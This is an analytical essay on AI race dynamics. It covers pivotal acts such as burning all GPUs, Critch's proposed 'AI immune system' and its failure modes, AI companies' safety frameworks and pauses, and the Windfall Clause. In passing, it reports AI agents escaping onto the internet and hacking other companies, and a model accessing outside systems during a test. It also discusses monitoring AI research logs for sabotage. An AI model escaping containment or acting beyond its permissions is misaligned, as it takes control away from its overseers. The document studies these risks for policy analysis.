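The definition of "pivotal" is strict because people are tempted to stretch it. Someone who studies how driverless lorries affect jobs could call that work pivotal by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace appears. A red ace is a superintelligence (an AI far smarter than any human) that turns out well, and a black ace is one that doesn't. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% is pivotal,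 while one that raises it from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal.

Under this definition, a pivotal act doesn't have to stop rivals. In one of the entry's examples, an AI builds a device that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. The simulated researchers would still have to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, but a one-week lead would give them about 190 years to do it. But most of the debate is about acts that prevent other projects from causing a catastrophe.

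### The argument for acting first

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay that first appeared in 2022, Yudkowsky argues roughly as follows:

1. Alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, is very hard for systems much smarter than people. Developers must also succeed on the first dangerous try, because failure kills everyone.
2. AI chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build such a system. Two years after the leader could destroy the world, five others could as well.
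3. If all the powerful actors hold back, they only gain time, unless progress in hardware and software stops worldwide.
4. Building a weak and safe system doesn't solve the problem, because somebody else will build a strong one.
5. So while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it for something big enough to prevent the others from destroying the world.

Yudkowsky also argues that no AI weak enough to be harmless could stop everyone else. His example of a big enough act is burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend it, and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power needed. An AI that could do it would probably have to design tiny machines and send them around the world, so its makers would need to have solved alignment already. His standard for solving it is low enough that he would accept a system with a less than 50% chance of killing over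 a billion people.

The second step has held up well for existing capabilities. At least six other developers matched GPT-5 within ten months of its release, faster than the five in two years that the step predicts. But GPT-5 could not destroy the world, and a more dangerous capability might spread more slowly if its developer kept it secret.

### How large a lead the plan needs

Bostrom says a project has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for it to dominate the world completely. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of Bostrom's 2014 book of that name, explains that a project might gain this advantage by developing strong superintelligence only months before anyone else. It could use those months to deal with potential rivals and set up a singleton, a single power that nobody can challenge.

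A pivotal act requires less power than governing rivals would, since the project only has to stop dangerous AI. The difference may be small in practice, because some rivals would be governments with armies, and stopping them against their will would take much of the power needed to rule them.

Even a long technological lead may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still built its own. Some people think an immediate attack on Soviet cities could have prevented this. Others doubt it, because the Americans had only a few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and army.

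For AI, the lead may be much shorter than four years. Suppose *n* projects will each finish a dangerous system at a random time within the same 24 months. Their finishing dates divide the 24 months into *n* + 1 periods with the same average length, so the expected gap between the first project and the second is 24/(*n* + 1) months. The chance that the gap is at least *m* months is (1 − *m*/24)ⁿ.

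| Projects | Expected lead | Chance of at least 3 months | Chance of at least 6 months | Chance of at least 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 77% | 56% | 25% |
| 5 | 4 months | 51% | 24% | 3% |
| 10 | 2.2 months | 26% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1.1 months | 7% | 0.3% | One in a million |

Before a rival catches up, the first project has to realise what it has built, align it, check the result, and plan and carry out the act that stops the others. If all of that takes six months, the strategy has a reasonable chance of working with two projects and almost none with twenty.

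The first project must also be careful. If only one project is careful and it is as fast as the rest, its chance of finishing first by at least six months is 28% with two projects, 5% with five and 0.02% with twenty. Precautions would probably slow the careful project down, which would lower these chances.

However, real projects don't start from the same point. The leader's head start depends on how many developers are close behind, and a newcomer that is two years behind doesn't shorten it. China's average lag of seven months is near the low end of the six months to three years that Yudkowsky mentions, but the leading American developers are much closer to each other. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index and was three points behind on another, according to Zvi's *AI #195* (2026). Either company might have a better unreleased model,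 but their public models suggest that neither leads by even a few months.

### Could automated research stretch a short lead?

A short lead could still be decisive if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the leader's models start making its research ten times faster, and the second project gets there three months later. By then, the leader has made 30 months' worth of progress at the old speed. The second project speeds up too, so the lead in calendar time is still three months, but the difference in capability is ten times what it would have been without the speedup. With twenty projects and an expected lead of 1.1 months, research would have to become about 26 times faster to produce the same difference.

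Recent evidence makes this more plausible than it was when Yudkowsky wrote the essay. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), which says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. In November, the evaluation group METR assessed how far Anthropic had automated its research. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, considers METR's findings substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away. Jurkovic also cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that AI was already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, had predicted for March 2027.

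However, faster research helps a pivotal act only if the leader keeps its lead and can use it for the work the act requires. OpenAI could automate its research at about the same time as Anthropic, and a two-week lead at ten times the speed equals only about five months of research at normal speed. A rival that steals the leader's weights would catch up immediately. Building equipment and installing it around the world would also take time, even if the AI designed it quickly.

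A more basic problem is that the leader needs the extra progress to be in alignment. If its AI does most of the alignment research, the leader has to trust the work of a system that it hasn't yet aligned. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how, in 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped onto the internet and later hacked other companies. A company that can't contain its agents during ordinary development is far from being able to trust one with a task as dangerous as burning all GPUs.

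Jurkovic, who expects very fast progress, wants AI companies to slow down sharply or pause within 6 to 12 months if the leader hasn't solved alignment, but doesn't suggest that the leader should use its AI to stop the others.

### Many builders eventually, few near the finish

The argument for a pivotal act starts from a world where many people can build dangerous AI, but the act works only if very few can. These claims are compatible because they concern different counts of developers.

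The number of actors past a fixed capability level affects the premise that somebody careless will eventually build a dangerous system. If each capable actor has a 1% chance of doing so, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with five actors and 63% with a hundred. The number of actors at the frontier affects the premise that the leader has time to act. Neither number affects how hard alignment is.

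The plan would make little sense if the same number of projects determined both the time to act and the danger to prevent. With five projects, there would be four months to act but only a 5% danger to prevent. With a hundred, there would be about a week to act and a 63% danger. The plan works best if a few developers reach the dangerous level well before everyone else, which resembles how AI capabilities have spread so far. This also means the plan can be both urgent and feasible only between the day the first project is ready and the day the second is.

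The act also has to stop everyone who could eventually build dangerous AI, including developers nobody has heard of yet. Yudkowsky says that if the leader stopped only Facebook's AI laboratory, an open-source group might destroy the world a year later. Destroying every GPU once wouldn't be enough either if factories could replace them, so the leader would have to keep watching chip production for as long as the danger lasted. The more people who could eventually build dangerous AI, the more the act resembles permanent control of the world's computing.

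### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks the plan does harm even if nobody carries it out. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that if other projects continue after a safe one succeeds, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he doesn't think this means the first project has to stop the others by force. Before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential people who had doubted the danger. Those people could then help regulate AI, so the company wouldn't have to do everything by itself at the last minute.

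A company that planned to sabotage its competitors would have to hire people who were comfortable with that. Other organisations would be reluctant to work with it, and as it grew, its employees would start to distrust each other. Once it had a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves. Employees change jobs, so the competitors would probably hear about the plan. They would then fear for their property and even their safety, and take more risks to build a powerful system first. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this would increase enmity, which makes every team less careful. Each additional competitor might also make such a plan.

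The forum post *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* models this as a game between two equally capable developers, though its author warns that they didn't check the results carefully. As a simple example of how the effect could arise, suppose each developer values its own safe AI at 1, either its rival's safe AI or no AI at 0, and a catastrophe at −1, and any project that goes ahead has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe.

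- If the first safe AI can stop the other project, the world takes the 60% risk only once. A developer that expects its rival to race gets −0.6 on average by staying out and −0.4 by racing, so it races.
- If nobody can stop anybody, two racing projects are both safe only 16% of the time. Racing against a rival is then worth −0.76, so the developer stays out.

Racing alone is worth −0.2 to a developer, less than the 0 each gets if neither races, so without pivotal acts neither would race. With them, both might race simply because each expects the other to. But the example also shows why pivotal acts appeal to people who think a race is inevitable. If both developers race anyway, being able to stop the other project reduces the chance of catastrophe from 84% to 60%.

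Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware quickly, in case an AI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds AGI unsafely. But he objects to AI developers being the ones who plan to do it.

### Many parties instead of one

In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes a way to get the same result without a single actor imposing it. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers that seem to be running a rogue AI. Building this would be a pivotal act if one company did it all, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each built part of it.

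Critch expects a process to be safer because it changes the world in small steps, and easier because it doesn't alarm everyone or require a company full of people willing to break the law. He acknowledges that it would involve many difficult coordination problems and doesn't predict that people will solve them. A process depends much less on the leader's head start, since nobody has to finish before a rival catches up. But it depends on enough countries taking part, because a rogue AI could run in a country that had refused the devices.

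Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounds less frightening than burning all GPUs only because it is vaguer. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter asked whether the system would fire at a computer in China or Russia. A third pointed out a problem with detecting rogue AI:

- An imprecise detector that reacts quickly would shut down computers everywhere.
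- An imprecise detector that reacts slowly would miss the AI.
- A precise detector that never received updates would have to work perfectly from the start.
- A precise detector that did receive updates would give the AI a way to attack it, for instance by hacking the people who write them.

These are good objections to the example, but they apply at least as strongly to a single project that tries to find and stop every rival.

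In a longer reply, a commenter argued that people should look for less destructive acts instead of ruling out such action entirely. If some group will destroy the world within a few years of AGI, adding partners and approvals could slow down the careful projects while the careless ones carry on. A project that does nothing is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but its inaction may make a disaster more likely overall. The commenter also worried that treating the subject as villainous would leave developers to improvise at the last minute.

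Others doubted that any single action would be enough. One commenter thought the term "pivotal act" leads people to overlook gradual change, such as a process that persuades a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. *Pivotal acts means something specific* makes the similar point that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic actions. Someone else questioned whether one unsafe AI would be enough to destroy a world that already had a safe one, since the leading project could use its AI to develop vaccines and deter attacks, and might grow faster than its rivals. The same person later conceded that less cautious projects might overtake the safe one because safety takes time.

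Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone outside the AI companies can be persuaded to act. One reader of Critch's first post called this the biggest crux, because people who favour pivotal acts mostly don't expect the United Nations or anyone else to listen. Another said that a plan that relies less on political skill must rely more on technical power, which leaves a pivotal act as the remaining option for someone who has given up on politics.

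### What Yudkowsky and Soares recommend now

In about 2013, MIRI planned to build a friendly AI that would transform the world. It later hoped for a limited AI that could do one pivotal thing under close supervision. MIRI (2024) announced that it had changed its strategy in 2023 and would now seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and it had found policymakers and the public more receptive to warnings than it expected. This is some evidence for Critch's view that outsiders can be persuaded, though agreeing to a halt is much harder than listening to a warning.

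The number of developers seems to have had little to do with MIRI's move away from its 2013 plan. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* also attributes the move mainly to evidence that alignment is hard. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book warning that everyone will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, as The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* reports. A page on the book's website, *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, answers no, arguing that it doesn't matter who wins the race or how careful they are, because current methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend.

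Even a single project under tight international control, with all others banned, would most likely end in everyone's death, according to MIRI (2025). Such a project would have no rivals and therefore no deadline, but it would still have to succeed on its first dangerous try. If MIRI is right, a longer lead wouldn't save a plan to act first and stop everyone else. People who think alignment is merely difficult can reasonably disagree, and on their view a lead of eight months instead of one could determine whether the plan succeeds.

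MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Yudkowsky and Soares also think people shouldn't attempt alignment at their current level of ability. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, for instance by uploading minds to computers, and let the smarter humans work on alignment. This resembles the example of the fifty fast researchers, except that the time would come from a worldwide halt instead of a lead over rivals. A halt fails if any capable group ignores it, so the proposed agreement covers what its members may do about countries that refuse to join.

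## Does voluntary restraint by AI companies survive more competitors?

A company can restrain itself without a treaty. Most of the leading American developers have published a safety framework, which lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will need if a model reaches them. In the early frameworks, companies also promised to stop if the safeguards weren't ready. By late 2026, much of that promise depended on what competitors did.

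### What the frameworks promise

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the High capability level needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In May, OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the April 2025 version, calls it a weak commitment and notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

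Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, covers four kinds of capability:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to invent new ones;
- sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive assets;
- automating research, above all AI research itself.

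For each of these, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If AI can automate AI research, for example, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour. It recommends that every frontier developer also show that even state-backed thieves could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

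In its original, stricter policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped this promise in a February 2026 rewrite, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said this had not happened yet but looked likely. So the unconditional promise to pause did not survive even the current number of competitors.

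Developers outside a safety regime also affect how expensive the recommended safeguards are. Anthropic thinks a developer's security should be good enough to stop the strongest attacker not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers inside such a regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats, but one capable developer outside it could raise the level of security everyone needs.

### What the clauses about rivals imply

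If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

One careless rival is enough to make this option available. If each rival independently has a 5% chance of releasing such a system in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three rivals, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet, because weakening one company's safeguards adds less danger when several unguarded systems are already available. OpenAI could still choose to keep its safeguards unchanged. The clause mentions only frontier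 developers, so on a strict reading OpenAI could not adjust in response to a follower that released an equally dangerous model six months later, even though that release would create much the same problem.

Anthropic makes three promises that depend on competitors:

- If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
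- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

A single competitor that is both close behind and careless voids both promises to delay. If each rival has a 5% chance of being such a competitor, one of the two promises still applies 86% of the time with three rivals, 60% with ten and 8% with fifty. These figures are too high, because Anthropic also needs evidence about its competitors and admits that it will often have too little. More rivals strengthen the promise to match better safeguards, because they are more likely to invent something worth copying.

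These promises may soon matter. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, for instance because AI has probably doubled the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator on November 10, 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, and it was still evaluating what the decision implied. If a highly capable model is imminent, the promise to delay while in the lead would apply only with clear evidence that competitors such as OpenAI won't soon have one too. Such evidence would be hard to find while Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models are about equally good.

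Competition also makes the evidence harder to share. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. A rival deciding whether Anthropic is safe enough to match would not have that evidence. Outside reviewers who see several companies' private reports could partly solve this, but covering fifty companies would take many reviewers.

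Anthropic's policy also allows arguments about marginal risk, the danger its models add to the danger other developers' models already pose. If Anthropic relies heavily on such an argument to go ahead, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

This argument becomes easier to make as the number of developers grows. Suppose each developer independently has a 2% chance of losing control of an AI and causing a catastrophe. With three other developers, one more raises the total risk from 5.9% to 7.8%. With fifty others, it raises the risk from 63.6% to 64.3%. The newcomer adds less than half as much risk in the second case, even though the total risk is far higher. For misuse, the marginal risk can fall almost to zero once any developer releases a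 suitable model without safeguards, since an attacker needs only one. Every company could then be right that its own safeguards make little difference, and all of them could drop their safeguards as a result.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

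If success means being first, at most one project can have a better-than-even chance. If all projects are equally placed, each has a 25% chance when OpenAI has three rivals, 9% when it has ten, and 2% when it has fifty, so the trigger would probably be met very late or never. If success just means building AGI within two years, several projects could qualify at once, and the charter has no rule for choosing between them. More rivals would make it likelier that at least one was careful, but OpenAI would remove only itself from the race by helping that one. The chosen project would still have two competitors if OpenAI had three rivals, and 49 if it had fifty.

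OpenAI has since moved away from the idea. The promise was still on its website in June 2026, but Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April left it out. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology broadly so that nobody holds the ring. The charter would instead have had developers join forces behind one careful project.

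### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive argues that competition can also spread good practice, which he calls the "race to the top" (Amodei, 2026). Many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Other developers can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry.

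The evidence for the recruiting effect is mostly Amodei's own experience, and a company that is interested in a practice may not adopt it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that candidates might praise a practice just to seem like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the companies they turn down.

Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to compete on safety. He believes that even the most careful company is not careful enough, which would make this a bad trade. Amodei also says the method works to some extent for companies that are behind, so a company could set a good example without trying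 to be first.

Recruiting puts pressure on companies that want the same people, as OpenAI and Anthropic often do. A low-cost follower that relies on distillation needs fewer top researchers, and one that hires mainly in Beijing probably doesn't lose many candidates to a company in San Francisco.

Customers will influence a follower if they care about safety and can choose their supplier. A bank might insist on a careful developer, but someone who wants the cheapest adequate model might not. People who download an open-weight model may never pay its developer anything, and some will prefer a model without safeguards.

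The press has the most influence over companies with a reputation to protect, such as Anthropic. It has less over obscure developers, and journalists can't follow fifty companies as closely as three.

Any number of developers can adopt published safety techniques, because they are easy to copy. However, many of Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse work only while the developer runs the model itself, so they are lost when someone downloads the weights. These include classifiers that block dangerous conversations, restricted access for trusted users and monitoring for new threats. An open-weight developer could copy methods that train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo that training fairly easily.

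Companies' voluntary safety practices probably influence other developers most when they become law. GovAI says the companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A developer covered by one of these laws has to comply even if it doesn't care about recruits or reputation. These laws are better evidence for the race to the top than stories about job candidates, although they don't cover developers below their thresholds and are hard to enforce against developers abroad.

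### Companies that held back in 2026

Some companies slowed down in 2026 without a law requiring it. On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test, and eWeek reported that OpenAI was tightening its controls. In November, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access.

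On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026). It did so mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, not in response to a security incident (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). It also said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. This wait could get longer (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

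Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause costs it sales but may not slow it much in the race to build better AI, because a company can still use an unreleased model for its own research. The 14-day wait is shorter but affects that research directly.

OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of restraint than Anthropic's delay, since a company whose models are getting into outside systems has its own reasons to stop and fix the problem. The pauses still show that a company can temporarily stop some frontier training even when a rival is equally advanced.

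Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, waiting six weeks would give up almost half its lead. The table gives a rough estimate of the chance that the leader loses first place by waiting, and of how that chance grows with more rivals. It uses the earlier model for pivotal acts, in which equally placed projects finish at random times within the same 24 months.

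| Rivals | 14-day wait | Six-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 21% |
| 10 | 19% | 48% |
| 50 | 63% | 95% |

With fifty rivals, an average of about three would pass the leader during a six-week delay. The figures for the 14-day wait are probably too high, because Anthropic can continue its research with older models. Distant followers also matter much less than they do in the model. But a company with many close rivals would have to accept losing its lead almost every time it paused, and under Amodei's own theory, it would then have less influence over the others.

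### Promises made together

Companies can reduce this disadvantage by making the same promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, publish a safety framework by early 2025, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Four more joined later. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, as well as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, but DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign.

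The promise to publish is easy to check, and the record is mixed. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that issued or updated frameworks in 2025, so at least eight of the 20 signatories did neither that year.

It is harder to tell which companies have kept their promise not to build a model that is too dangerous, because each sets its own limit and mostly judges for itself whether it has reached it. OpenAI's August pause fits the promise well. Anthropic's current policy fits it less well because it lets the company proceed when the industry's overall risk is high, as long as its own contribution is small enough. If companies can lower their standards whenever a competitor does, the least careful competitor limits how much a shared promise protects people.

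Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research and good practice, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Sharing is useful even if some developers stay out, because the members still learn from one another. But a company may be less willing to describe its models' weaknesses to fifty competitors than to five.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body. OpenAI has promised to work with other frontier companies on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and Anthropic's policy suggests that independent bodies could review companies' safety arguments until governments do. A common standard would help with the clauses about rivals, because companies could agree in advance on what counts as a comparable safeguard or a strong argument. Checking compliance takes roughly ten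 times as much work for fifty companies as for five, although writing the standard takes about the same amount. A voluntary body has little power over a developer that doesn't need its approval to find users, but it could gain some if cloud companies or large customers refused to deal with developers that failed its checks.

### If only the leaders hold back

Restraint by the leading companies still covers the newest capabilities, whose dangers people understand least. If followers are four to seven months behind, the leaders have that long to find out what a new model can do and warn others. The leaders also have the hardware to run the most AI systems as researchers, so their precautions matter most if people first lose control of AI through large-scale automated research.

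Delays by leading developers can slow followers too, because followers copy so much from them. Suppose a leader that is seven months ahead delays its next model by six weeks. If followers made all their progress by copying, they would also arrive six weeks later and the lag would still be seven months. If they copied nothing, the lag would shrink to about five and a half months. The actual effect is probably somewhere in between, so the delay would give everyone some extra time but also reduce the leader's lead.

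Protecting model weights has the clearest benefit. A leading developer that prevents theft slows the spread of dangerous capabilities, and this protection becomes more valuable as more groups want to steal the weights. Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore worthwhile even if no other company follows its example, provided the delay makes the weights harder to steal.

Restraint by the leading developers does much less to prevent misuse of capabilities that trailing developers' models already have. If an open-weight model can help someone attack a power grid, an attacker whom Claude or ChatGPT refuses will usually turn to that model instead.

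## Would a promise to share extreme profits pay out if many firms split them?

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of any extreme profits, because AI could put many people out of work while most of the gains go to the shareholders of a few companies.

The promise costs little if a company makes it early, while a windfall still looks unlikely. In a shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagine a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the promise has an expected cost today of about $650 million, roughly 1.6 times what the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

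O'Keefe and colleagues think AI could be a natural oligopoly, where one or a few firms dominate, because serving extra customers is cheap and data from one task can help with others. They add that economists disagree about this, and that each industry might have its own monopoly if AI skills prove hard to transfer between tasks.

### What the clause pays as firms divide the profits

The amount a company owes depends on its yearly profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues give these rates as an illustration:

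| Profit as a share of world product | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Hardly any company has reached even the second bracket. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of gross world product, and only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned more than 0.1%.

Suppose AI firms together earn profits equal to 10% of world product. If a single firm earns all of it, that firm owes 1.809% of world product, or about 18% of its profit. Five equal firms earn 2% each and owe 0.209% each, or 1.045% in total. Ten equal firms owe 0.09% in total, and a hundred equal firms owe nothing.

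The total payout falls as more firms split the profits, because each firm's profits start in the bottom bracket. For *n* equal firms, up to ten, the total is 2 − 0.191*n* percent of world product, so each additional firm reduces it by about a tenth of what a single firm would have paid.

Splitting profits among firms reduces the payout much more suddenly when the total profits are smaller. In one example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion. If two firms split the same profit equally, each earns just under 1% of world product, and together they owe only $45 billion. If nineteen firms split it equally, they owe nothing.

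These sums depend on how many firms earn a lot, not on how many can build the technology. If one firm earned 9% of world product and ten others earned 0.1% each, firms would pay 1.609% of world product under the clause, compared with 0.089% if all eleven split the same total equally. So if most customers stayed with the leader, the sums would change little even if other firms matched its models a few months later.

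### Competition also shrinks the profits

Competing firms usually cut their prices, so total profit would probably fall below 10%. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) models AI suppliers that each choose how much to sell. With *m* equal firms, their total profit from market power is proportional to 1/*m*, so going from one firm to five removes 80% of it. The last two columns below apply this scaling to the whole 10%.

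| Equal firms | Payment if total profit stays at 10% of world product | Total profit if competition shrinks it | Payment if competition shrinks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81% | 10% | 1.81% |
| 2 | 1.62% | 5% | 0.62% |
| 5 | 1.05% | 2% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 1% | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |

Some of the profit would be an ordinary return on chips and buildings, which competition doesn't remove, so the actual payment would probably fall between the two cases. Five firms that compete hard might still pay very little.

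The profit that AI developers lose to competition goes to their buyers, who pay lower prices, and possibly to suppliers such as chip makers, who may be able to charge more if developers compete for their products. A profit-sharing clause signed only by AI developers would not cover a chip maker's windfall.

A small payment isn't necessarily bad, because if competition passes most of the gains to buyers, there is less extreme wealth to share. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that the clause would be less necessary if antitrust cases broke up an AI monopoly. But lower prices are least helpful to people who have lost their income, and a hundred firms could automate most jobs without owing the unemployed anything under the clause.

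### Could the clause make a race safer?

A firm that has promised to share its winnings has less to gain by winning. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this effect to the race model of 2013, where teams with higher enmity towards their rivals are less careful. The winner donates a fraction τ of the prize. Suppose every firm, winner or loser, values the donated money at a fraction *v* of what it would be worth to keep. The clause then multiplies enmity by

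(1 − τ)/(1 − τ(1 − *v*)).

If firms pledge the whole prize (τ = 1), enmity falls to zero and everyone takes full precautions, but even the winner gets only *v*. Signing is worthwhile if *v* exceeds the firm's expected payoff from racing without a clause. That payoff falls as more rivals join the race, because each firm is less likely to win and the winner is less careful.

The table applies their formulas to firms that sign before they know who is ahead and find out during the race, with enmity set to 0.5 and maximum capability set to 2.

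| Competing firms | Risk of disaster without the clause | Lowest *v* at which firms would pledge everything |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 81% | 0.10 |

So each firm becomes more willing to sign as competitors join. With five firms, some would sign even if they would rather see a rival win and keep the money than see it donated.

Bova and colleagues also consider a clause that firms sign after they learn who is ahead. If the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 50% and *v* is 0.7, a pledge of 59% of the prize is enough for full safety and raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.82. Firms that have already signed would therefore usually want to keep the clause as they learn more, except for a leader so far ahead that it would take full precautions anyway, since the clause only costs it money.

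One assumption behind these results is that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This protects each firm from giving up profits alone, but it also lets a single firm block the deal. Extra firms make a refusal more likely, though their greater willingness to sign would partly offset this.

The model's second assumption is that one firm wins the entire prize. Because the firms never split the profits, twenty of them can compete without reducing the payment. Bova and colleagues leave races with several winners to future work.

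The rates that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest would also have a much smaller effect than a pledge of the whole prize. At those rates, a firm that earned 10% of world product would donate 18% of its profit. With *v* at 0.7, that would reduce enmity by 13%, which would raise a leader's safety level from 50% to about 58%.

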